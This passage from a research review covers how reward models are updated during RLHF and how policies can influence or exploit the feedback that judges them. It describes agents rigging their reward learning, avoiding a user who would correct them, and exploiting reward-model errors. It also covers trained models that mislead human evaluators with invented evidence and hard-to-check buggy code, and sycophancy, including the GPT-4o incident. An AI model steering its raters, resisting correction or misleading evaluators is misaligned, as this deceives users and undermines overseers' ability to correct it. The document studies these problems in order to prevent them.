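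The harm from unbalanced updates varied between models. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the policy averaged 15.4 on five sets of mathematics problems without the corrections and 16.7 with them. A policy trained by GRPO on the program's verdicts alone averaged 14.5, which was lower than the score with even the unbalanced reward model. In all these experiments, the policy also received the program's verdict directly. This limited the damage a bad reward model could do, a protection that training on human preferences usually lacks.

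### The reward model's own scores

Other methods update the reward model without new judgements. A reward model that always labels the response it scores highest as the winner becomes more confident without learning anything new about what people prefer. Two papers from 2026 nevertheless report improvements.

The first method, R2M, comes from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. It gives the reward model both the text and the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes an answer. After each policy update, R2M labels the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, then trains the reward model on that pair. An extra term in the loss widens the gaps between scores. The training changes only the final scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states, so the updates take little compute.

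The researchers tested the method on chat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and on summarisation with a smaller model. They adjusted the chat figures for answer length.

| Reward model | Chat win rate | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer trained on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no training | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Hidden states added, trained on its own labels (R2M) | 34.5% | 81.6% |

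Without the hidden states, self-labelling improved chat but worsened summaries. The drop on summaries may not be due to self-labelling, since further training on properly labelled pairs gave a similar result, 67.3%. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the chat win rate was only 25.4%, so the hidden states contributed useful information. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6% on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by an AI judge.

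This fits the rule that reprocessing old evidence adds no new evidence about preferences. The policy is a second pretrained network, and its hidden states give the reward model access to what the policy learned about language. They can help the reward model apply old judgements to new answers, but they do not record what people think of those answers.

SAVE, the method in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, selects its labels more carefully. It adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. SAVE labels answers that score clearly above this prediction as good and those clearly below it as bad. It discards answers close to the prediction, filtering less strictly as training continues. It then trains the reward model to score the good answers further above the predicted average and the bad ones further below.

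SAVE raised the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. Accuracy on the benchmark of human preferences rose only from 68.4% to 68.6%, and with a different policy it fell to 67.5%. Simpler versions of self-labelling did worse. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, as R2M does, left the average at about 76%. The paper explains that this trains the reward model to score two equally good answers differently, so it learns superficial differences between them. Using the actual average score of each group of answers, instead of a learned prediction, reduced accuracy to about 69%.

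It is also unclear how much SAVE gained from following the policy. When the researchers froze the policy and updated only the reward model, average accuracy still reached 76.5%. Extra training on stored preference pairs gave 76.4%. On a chat benchmark, a new policy trained with the finished reward model had the highest win rate, at 54.2%, compared with 53.3% for a policy trained while the reward model was changing and 51.7% for one trained with the original frozen reward model. In this experiment, self-labelling helped the next run more than the current one, but the differences are small and a language model judged the answers.

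### What self-labelling can correct

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true value plus a random error, both normally distributed, and the error is unrelated to anything in the text. If the model ranks 72% of random pairs correctly, then the highest-scoring of eight answers is better than the lowest-scoring one about 93% of the time. The model's labels for these extreme pairs are more reliable than its usual judgements, so by training on them it may learn features of good answers that also help it rank closer pairs.

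Suppose instead that the error comes from overrating long answers. The highest-scoring answer will often be a long one, so the labels repeat the mistake. Length is also easy for a network to detect, so training on these labels strengthens the bias. Self-labelling can average out random errors, but it reinforces systematic ones, which matter more in policy training because a policy can learn to exploit them.

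The sources discussed earlier can correct such a bias. Raters can reject a long answer, demonstrations can show that good answers are shorter, and a program can mark a long solution wrong. With self-made labels, evidence against the bias would have to come from elsewhere in the reward model or, as in R2M, from another network.

### Written criticism and criteria

Some systems train a model that gives written feedback alongside the policy. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, which they call a critic, to comment on an agent's attempts at a task. This critic is different from the value-predicting network that PPO uses. The agent tries again after receiving a comment, and the critic's reward depends on how much the agent's score improves. The agent's typical failures changed during training, so comments that were useful early on could become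 irrelevant later.

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, freezing the critic lowered results in all four test environments. In a simulated science laboratory, the score fell from 82.9 to 68.6, below the 79.1 the policy reached without a critic. On a simulated shopping site, it fell from 90.0 to 83.6, still slightly above the 82.4 without a critic. The frozen critic also missed the training that would have taught it to write useful comments, so these gaps do not measure the effect of outdated feedback alone. The shopping results suggest that outdated feedback did contribute, since the frozen critic did well early on and fell behind later.

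Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence of decay in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained a generative reward model to write better assessments. Such models often reach the right verdict for bad reasons, so the researchers also rewarded assessments that made the same main points as ones written by people. Few datasets include human assessments, so they trained another model to predict this reward where those were missing. When they froze that second model, its accuracy gradually declined as the assessments it had to score changed, but it stayed accurate when they updated it at every step. With some steps running in parallel, their whole method added 26% to training time for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

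People wrote those assessments only once. Another language model compared each new assessment with the stored human one, so every update could use the same human assessments. Written reasons, like demonstrations, are easier to reuse than a simple choice between two old answers.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan et al., 2026) applies the same idea to rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Its system adds criteria as new kinds of failure appear and sets aside criteria that no longer matter. The system uses these rubrics to improve an agent's prompts, tools and memory, while the underlying language model stays fixed. A change takes effect only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks by a set margin. On unseen tasks, the method averaged 53.7% with a Qwen model, compared with 49.2% for the best alternative. EvoLM, EvoRubrics and DynamicRubric, which the paper cites,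 update rubrics together with the policy itself.

Both agent systems change the feedback but keep the final standard fixed. Li and colleagues warn that if their external reward is biased, the critic and the policy may both learn to satisfy that bias.

### When does updating beat freezing?

Continuous updating helps when the policy has moved to answers that the old reward model scores wrongly and the updates contain evidence of the error. Before adopting it, developers can ask what new data would lower the score of an answer that the policy now often gives. Data labeled only from the reward model's existing scores would not do so directly. Even good evidence may change little if the policy has barely moved or has no shortcut to exploit, as in the runs without the length feature.

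The updates must also keep the reward model accurate on a suitable mix of answers. The mathematics experiment shows that current, correct labels are not enough if they let the reward model learn an easier task than intended. Developers can balance good and bad answers to the same prompt and keep some older data. They also need to limit how far the policy moves with each version of the reward model, though the collapse of earlier online methods shows that small steps alone may not be enough.

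Developers also need a test that stays the same when the reward model is updated, because scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. For mathematics, a program can check the answers. For human preferences, developers need new comparisons of the policy's current answers, which they keep out of training. If a new version of the reward model does worse on these comparisons than the old one, they can go back to the old one rather than train the policy on bad scores.

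These conditions are easiest to meet when feedback is automatic. None of these 2026 experiments had people judge a policy's new answers while it trained. With human raters, updating between rounds still has better support, but the tenfold saving in the Google DeepMind simulation is a good reason to test continuous updating with real people.

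## Can a policy influence the reward model that will judge it?

When raters judge a policy's latest answers, the policy supplies the data from which its next reward model learns. A policy's behaviour therefore affects the standard that will later judge it. A policy could then earn higher scores by giving better answers, or by behaving in ways that lead to a more generous reward model. (A policy can also mislead raters about a single pair of answers, but the concern here is its effect on what the reward model goes on to learn.)

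### Finding out what people want, or choosing it

Suppose an assistant has to deliver either A or B. People are equally likely to want either one, and the assistant doesn't know which they want. A is worth 10 if they want it, B is worth 4 if they want it, and the wrong item is worth nothing. If the assistant asks and delivers what people request, it earns 10 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 7.

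Now suppose the assistant can steer the answer, perhaps with a leading question, so that people always say A. It learns that they want A, delivers A and scores 10 every time. But half of the people wanted B, so the true value averages only 5. An assistant that maximises the learned score will steer because A scores higher than B. If both scored 10, asking without steering would score the same.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that help to analyse such cases. In their framework, an agent acts and learns its reward function at the same time. A learning process takes the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations and assigns a probability to each candidate reward function R. Write R̄(h) for the average of the candidates, weighted by those probabilities. The process is unriggable if

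Σ P(h | π) · R̄(h), summed over all histories h, is the same for every policy π

and this also holds from any later point in the episode. Otherwise it is riggable. In the example, asking leads on average to half of A's reward function plus half of B's, while steering leads to A's alone, so the process is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change:

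P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all possible environments μ

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the answer as final. If the parents always agree, asking reveals a fact that the choice of parent cannot change, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child cannot make either career more likely, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because the child's choice of parent determines the answer whenever the two would disagree.

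Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't true. Armstrong and colleagues proved that, given a large enough set of possible environments, each unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward functions. Even so, an agent in an unriggable process can behave unacceptably. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white and earns a point if white wins, or plays as black and earns a point if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides. Both rewards remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

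### Paying to change the standard

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose something worse under every candidate reward function. Suppose steering lowers the assistant's score by 1 point, whatever people want. Steering and then delivering A is worth 9 if people want A and −1 if they want B. Delivering A without steering is worth 10 or 0, which is better in both cases. But if the assistant neither asks nor steers, its learned reward function stays split between the two candidates, and delivering A scores only 5. Steering scores 9 and asking scores 7, so the assistant steers despite the penalty.

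Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the candidate reward functions leads the best policy to make one.

They also trained agents in a small grid containing two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Collecting the money earned 10 under the banker's reward function, collecting the stethoscope earned 1 under the doctor's, and each step subtracted 0.1. The researchers defined the correct career as whatever the mother would say. When both parents would have said doctor, the agent learned not to ask them. Until it asked, it was scored on the average of the two reward functions, so walking to the money scored 4.9, while asking would have limited its score to less than 1. Under the doctor's reward function, which was the correct one, it received −0.1, compared with 0.9 for an agent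 that acted on what the mother would have said.

That second agent used the paper's remedy, which bases the reward on the feedback people would have given if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The closest equivalent in RLHF is a reward model trained only on answers from the reference policy. The current policy cannot influence this reward model, but new feedback cannot correct the model either when the policy finds an answer that it overrates. Armstrong and colleagues accept a similar drawback. They expect any learning process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, so developers who want an unriggable one must decide a great deal in advance.

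### Judging the future by the current reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse another remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed for programs that can rewrite themselves. An ordinary agent expects to collect whatever reward its future reward functions assign. The remedy is to have the agent evaluate all future outcomes with the reward function it has now. If Rₖ is the reward function at step k and s is the state of the world, the agent maximises

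Rₖ(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ(sₖ₊₂) + … instead of Rₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ₊₂(sₖ₊₂) + …

A more generous reward function tomorrow then adds nothing to the value of today's plan.

One side effect is that the agent can act inconsistently over time. If its reward function changes, it may spend some steps undoing its earlier work. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent the change, even if the change would correct a mistake. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid in which the agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. Meeting the user corrects the error. An agent that plans for changes to its reward function avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds.

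Ignoring future changes also has a drawback, as the choice between A and B shows. Before the assistant asks, A scores 5 and B scores 2 under the average reward function. Asking would lead the assistant to deliver B half the time, which lowers the average from 5 to 3.5 by current standards, so an assistant that anticipates the change avoids asking. An assistant that ignores the change has no reason to avoid the question but also no reason to ask it, and may deliver A for a true value of 5. Current-reward evaluation therefore removes the incentive to seek people's answers as well as the incentive to steer them. Uninfluenceable learning preserves the incentive to seek information, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might do so by unwelcome means, such as interrogating the user.

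### Screening new experience

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned current-reward evaluation into a practical training method. The method treats each new experience (a situation, an action, the reward and what followed) as a possible change to what the agent values. When the observed reward differs enough from the reward model's prediction, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies' behaviour with the current reward model and value estimates, and keeps the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as high as the other.

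In one test, an agent is meant to push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom of the grid gives 5 unearned points. A copy of the agent that learns from those points pushes the box down to collect more. The current reward model scores this behaviour lower, so the method discards the experience.

Across four grid environments and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward, while policies from ordinary training learned the exploits. The method needs some initial data without exploits. In the box task, 300 steps of training in a safe version were enough in every run, but without them the method did no better than ordinary training. On the robot tasks, it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training.

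The researchers also tried freezing the reward model after its initial training, then letting the policy learn from its scores with no screening. This worked as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. A policy cannot alter a frozen reward model, and in those tasks the initial data was enough to train the reward model.

Freezing the reward model after training it on the initial data failed in some tasks. In Absent Supervisor, the agent should always avoid a punishment cell, but the cell reduces its reward only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor was always present in the initial data but only half the time afterwards. With the frozen reward model, nine of ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the true reward. Freezing also did badly in Tomato Watering, where stepping on a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. Opryshko and colleagues call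 the comparison with their own method unfair here, because their method had an accurate model of the environment. In one run with a simulated walking robot, the policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model until the predicted reward far exceeded anything achievable.

Screening preserves the reward model's existing preferences, including mistaken ones. Opryshko and colleagues point out that an exploit the reward model already scores highly would pass the test. In RLHF, the rule could also block corrections. If raters begin to penalise a fault that the current reward model rewards, a policy trained on their verdicts will score lower under that model, and the method would discard the new verdicts. The experiments had no human raters, so they did not test this.

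### Feedback loops that need no plan

A policy can change its next reward model without any planning. In the earlier example with two groups of raters, training made answer C rare, and this alone reversed the reward model's ranking of A and B. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the idea of performative stability, studies such feedback loops in general. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

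Even if repeated retraining reaches a point where refitting changes nothing, a different model may perform better. Suppose a forecaster gives one group a chance of ½ + θ of some outcome and an equally large group a chance of ½ − θ. The actual chances partly follow the forecast and are ½ + (0.2 + 0.2θ) and ½ − (0.2 + 0.2θ). Starting from θ = 0, retraining moves θ to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and it eventually settles at 0.25. The forecasts then match the actual chances, with an average squared error of 0.188. Yet a θ of 0.33 would lower the error to 0.183, because more extreme forecasts make the outcomes more certain and so easier to predict.

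A reward model at a stable point fits raters' verdicts on the policy it produces, but a different reward model might have produced a policy that people like more. Minimising prediction error across the whole loop wouldn't necessarily find that reward model, because a policy could make verdicts easier to predict by producing pairs of answers with an obvious winner, without improving the better answer.

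Retraining may also never converge. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), states that the convergence guarantee mentioned earlier holds when ε < γ/β, where ε is how strongly the data respond to the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss and β is its smoothness constant. When data change abruptly, for example because people act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold, there may be no stable point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although the best value is ½.

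### When looking ahead helps

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, apply this kind of analysis to RLHF in rounds. They show that a policy which took the next reward model into account would maximise

current score + the answer's effect on the next reward model's scores

Ordinary training omits the second term. For a reward model trained with squared error on true values, an answer's effect on its own score is roughly proportional to

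−(current score − true value) × (sensitivity of the score to training)²

The reward therefore falls for overrated answers and rises for underrated ones. By this account, looking ahead makes a policy less likely to exploit the reward model's errors, because the next round of feedback will correct them.

In the example with A and B, looking ahead had the opposite effect because the assistant could change what people said as well as which answers they judged. Gauthier and colleagues assume that labels reflect true value, so their policy affects only which answers people judge. Even with such labels, looking ahead carries some risk. The full second term includes an answer's effect on the scores of all the policy's other answers, so a policy could gain from answers that lead the reward model to overrate the rest. The approximations that the researchers tested include only an answer's effect on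 its own score.

In a small simulation, ordinary training approached the best behaviour and then drifted away from it, while training with the correction reached it. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent people's true values, and a larger reward model substantially improved ordinary training.

The team also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 updates, with another Llama model as the simulated rater. On 817 questions designed to test truthfulness, a larger language model preferred the corrected policy to the ordinary one in 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. The corrected policy's training used the simulated rater to help choose which answers to train on, and this extra information may explain some of its lead. A second version, which estimated the correction from changes between successive reward models, won 55% of comparisons excluding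 ties, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. This is modest evidence that ordinary training in rounds produces a worse policy because it ignores the next reward model.

### Preferences that the system changes

The discussion so far has assumed that people's preferences are fixed, so the only question was whether the reward model learned them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider systems that change the preferences themselves. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially values seeing them at −100, but exposure makes him a believer who values it at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each counted as he gives it, will convert him, because it loses 100 at the first step, breaks even at the second and comes out ahead from the third.

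Holding the system to Bob's original preferences avoids this, but it works badly for someone whose original preferences are bad for him. A therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have questioned. Collecting new feedback may not help, because if the system has kept his preferences from changing, he can sincerely express the same ones again. Satisfying original preferences can also lead to regret. A man who longs to be a poet may hate the life once the system has helped him become one.

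Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including satisfying a person's initial, current or final preferences. Each either allows influence people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. The strictest allows only policies that every version of the person would find at least as good as having no system, and in Bob's case only inaction qualifies. The definition of an uninfluenceable process doesn't solve this problem either, because it assumes there is a fact about what Bob wants that the system cannot change.

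The risk depends on who gives the feedback. A contractor who compares isolated answers has little time to be changed by them, while a user who talks to one chatbot for months and also rates its answers is much more exposed to its influence.

### When does ordinary training reward influence?

A standard policy update treats the current scores as fixed, so it rewards an answer only for its own score and not for making the next reward model give higher scores. This holds even when developers update the reward model continuously, provided each answer counts as a complete episode. If training instead rewards a whole conversation according to the user's final rating, the policy can raise its reward directly by influencing the user's opinion during the conversation.

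A policy that ignores the future can still use some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues show that optimizing over a longer horizon can discourage clickbait, because the later loss of trust then counts against it, but also makes slow forms of influence worthwhile.

Selecting among agents can also reward them for influencing their future circumstances, even when individual training updates do not. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next one by a full point. Agents trained only on the current reward almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with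 copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although no individual update rewarded it, because selection favoured agents that had raised their own later rewards.

The same selection method made a simulated news recommender more accurate sooner, and the recommender also changed users' interests faster and further. Recommendations always changed users in this simulation by design, so the result shows only that selection can strengthen such an effect. Even without selection, Q-learning agents trained only on the current reward kept cooperating in three of five runs, because the algorithm confused the effect of a move with the circumstances in which the agent usually made it.

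Developers of language models also apply selection when they compare several trained policies and build the next round on the best one. Suppose one policy asks people whether they want A or B, and another happens to steer them towards A. If each policy is scored by a reward model trained on its own feedback, the steering policy scores 10 and the asking policy 7, though the steering policy's true value is 5. The steering policy would then be selected even if no policy update had favoured steering.

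Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem in their simple tests by rotating agents among copies of the environment, so that each agent's influence benefited another agent. Rotation did not work in the news simulation. The equivalent in RLHF would be to score each policy with a reward model trained on a different policy's answers, but that training data would cover the scored policy's answers less well. Developers could instead choose between policies by finding people whom neither policy has influenced and asking them what they wanted and whether they got it.

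The evidence for deliberate influence on a future reward model comes from proofs, grid environments and small simulations. The Llama experiment tested a correction for feedback loops and did not test for deliberate influence. None of these studies tested whether a language model trained on human comparisons over several rounds learns to shape its next reward model, or whether selection between rounds makes this more likely.

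## Which errors survive repeated feedback?

Even a policy that has no influence on its next reward model can earn reward from raters' mistakes. People overlook bugs in a long program, prefer a confident answer to a correct one, and approve of advice that they later regret. An answer's score can therefore be wrong for two reasons:

score − considered value = (score − raters' value) + (raters' value − considered value)

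Here the raters' value is the score that would reproduce the verdicts raters actually give. The considered value is the score that would reproduce the verdicts they would endorse with more time, knowledge or hindsight. The difference between the reward model's score and the raters' value is the fitting gap, and the difference between the raters' value and the considered value is the judgement gap. (Since raters disagree, both values are averages over people.)

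New comparisons record what raters think of the policy's latest answers, so training the reward model on them shrinks the fitting gap. They contain no direct evidence about the judgement gap, because the same kind of rater makes them under the same conditions.

In the earlier example, a reward model picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers, and true value and error each have a variance of 1. If the fitting gap and the judgement gap contribute equally to the error, the winning answer's true value averages 1.8, and each gap adds an average of 0.9 to its score. If new comparisons then remove the fitting gap completely, the average true value rises to 2.0, so the feedback helps. But the judgement gap's contribution also rises, to 1.0. With the reward model's own errors gone, raters' errors account for a larger share of the winner's advantage.

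### How a small bias grows

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, is the most studied error of this kind. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) rule out fitting error by assuming unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit them exactly. They prove that if raters on average favour answers that endorse a user's false belief, the reward model does too, and that optimisation against it, at least when mild, makes such answers more common.

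Suppose the reference policy endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer an endorsement to a correction 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry reward gap between the two is log 1.5, or about 0.41. With the KL coefficient β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so it endorses the belief 94% of the time. Another round of comparisons would not help, because raters would again choose the endorsement 60% of the time. If developers also used the new policy as the reference for that round, the share would rise to 99.9%.

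The theorem uses an average of log-odds, so a few pairs in which raters strongly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by adding pressure from the user, such as a wrong suggestion, to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. No raters judged these answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the reward models had learned a human bias or made an error of their own.

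### Convincing without being correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested policies on people directly. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote Python programs. The team trained both policies with PPO, then asked 35 people to judge the arguments, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

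Training barely changed how often the policies' answers were right, but people approved them more often afterward. The last column covers only the problems the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
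| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained policies defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task and slightly more time on the programs.

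The experiment had no second round of feedback. On the reading task, however, evaluators approved about two thirds of these wrong answers (last column), which suggests that a reward model retrained on their verdicts would have learned to reward the arguments that misled them.

In the programming task, the main problem was that simple tests miss many bugs, whoever runs them. The task used no learned reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as different evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). When the team trained policies on full correctness instead, the policies became more accurate and misled people far less.

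Time pressure during labelling explains less than one might expect. The reward model for the reading task learned from evaluators who had no time limit, yet the policy trained with it still misled the timed evaluators.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar failure later appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

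OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Offline evaluations before the update's release generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response.

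The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

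In this case both the training signal and the user test counted immediate approval, so the test was poorly suited to detecting answers that pleased people without helping them. But the primary signal had limited sycophancy, so the episode does not show that all feedback rewards flattery. The outcome depended on the choice and weighting of signals, though OpenAI's account does not measure how much each change contributed. Meta's team had avoided training its social chatbot directly on thumbs-up ratings for a similar reason.

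### How much comes from raters?

People tend to rate agreement highly. In both studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers. The pattern is weaker and less uniform in the preference data that developers train on.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user, and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

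| Dataset | Who compared the answers | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers judging as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a study of diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in each of the first two datasets, close to the 60% in the worked example. This was often the right choice because the user's claim was valid. A reward model trained on such data could still learn to favor agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

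The contrast on invalid claims suggests that the judgement gap depends on who compares the answers and what developers ask them to do. This loosely fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more because they share the mistaken beliefs in those prompts. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the comparison does not isolate the raters' role.

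Two other studies from 2026 looked at when in training sycophancy appears. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one family, the largest rise on a test of opinions came later, from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

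*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, by Yao, Parihar and colleagues, distinguishes shifting towards a claim in the prompt from abandoning a stated answer when the user objects. Models trained only to predict text already shifted towards such claims, and shifted further if a professor made them. But they largely kept their stated answers when the user merely objected, while every model with later training abandoned its answers more readily.

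These findings weaken the claim that raters are the main source of sycophancy, but raters may still contribute to it. The models were small, and the preference stage Yang and colleagues examined used DPO or a related method rather than training against a reward model. They also point out that larger models already trained on preferences wrote much of the text used in the earlier stage.

Developers can also introduce a bias towards sycophancy without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with judging criteria that either emphasised or suppressed those values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by 3 percentage points. Without any training, placing a matching user profile before the question raised it by 7 points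 across 14 models.

### Expert raters

One response is to hire raters who know more. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowdworkers judged supportive conversations. Where the experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw it as validating or understanding in 48% of conversations, while no two experts disagreed in that way.

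*Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that two experts disagreed on the same item 50.1% of the time in MultiPref, a dataset with separate crowd and expert labels. Crowd and expert labels produced the same ranking of whole models, but reward models train on individual comparisons, where the choice of rater matters more. Replacing experts with an AI judge may not reflect expert standards, since three AI judges agreed with the crowd's majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority.

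Hiring experts means assuming that their judgments under working conditions are close to what people would endorse on reflection. This is most plausible for errors of fact, but experts can be misled even about these. Wen and colleagues' coding policy misled students who were experienced Python programmers.

### Help from AI critics and debaters

Developers can instead give raters more information, but this does not reliably reduce errors. In Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, after searching online to check them. In another study, giving people arguments for both possible answers had no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy where the model was wrong.

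Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that an AI assistant made people better at checking facts, but that people relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on claims about little-known science and technology, with judges chosen so that about half started with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate raised non-experts' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after) when non-experts instead talked with a single AI adviser, a setup meant to imitate the feedback in RLHF. *AI Debate Aids Assessment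 of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate had an advantage over a single adviser, on claims about COVID-19.

Debate depends on raters recognising the better argument when both sides are equally skilled. Raters still chose correctly only 57.6% of the time. In a separate comparison, a weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results were mixed when weaker AI models acted as judges.

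Few studies have used debate to train a policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics with a weaker, frozen AI judge. Without a critic, the policy learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, and accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

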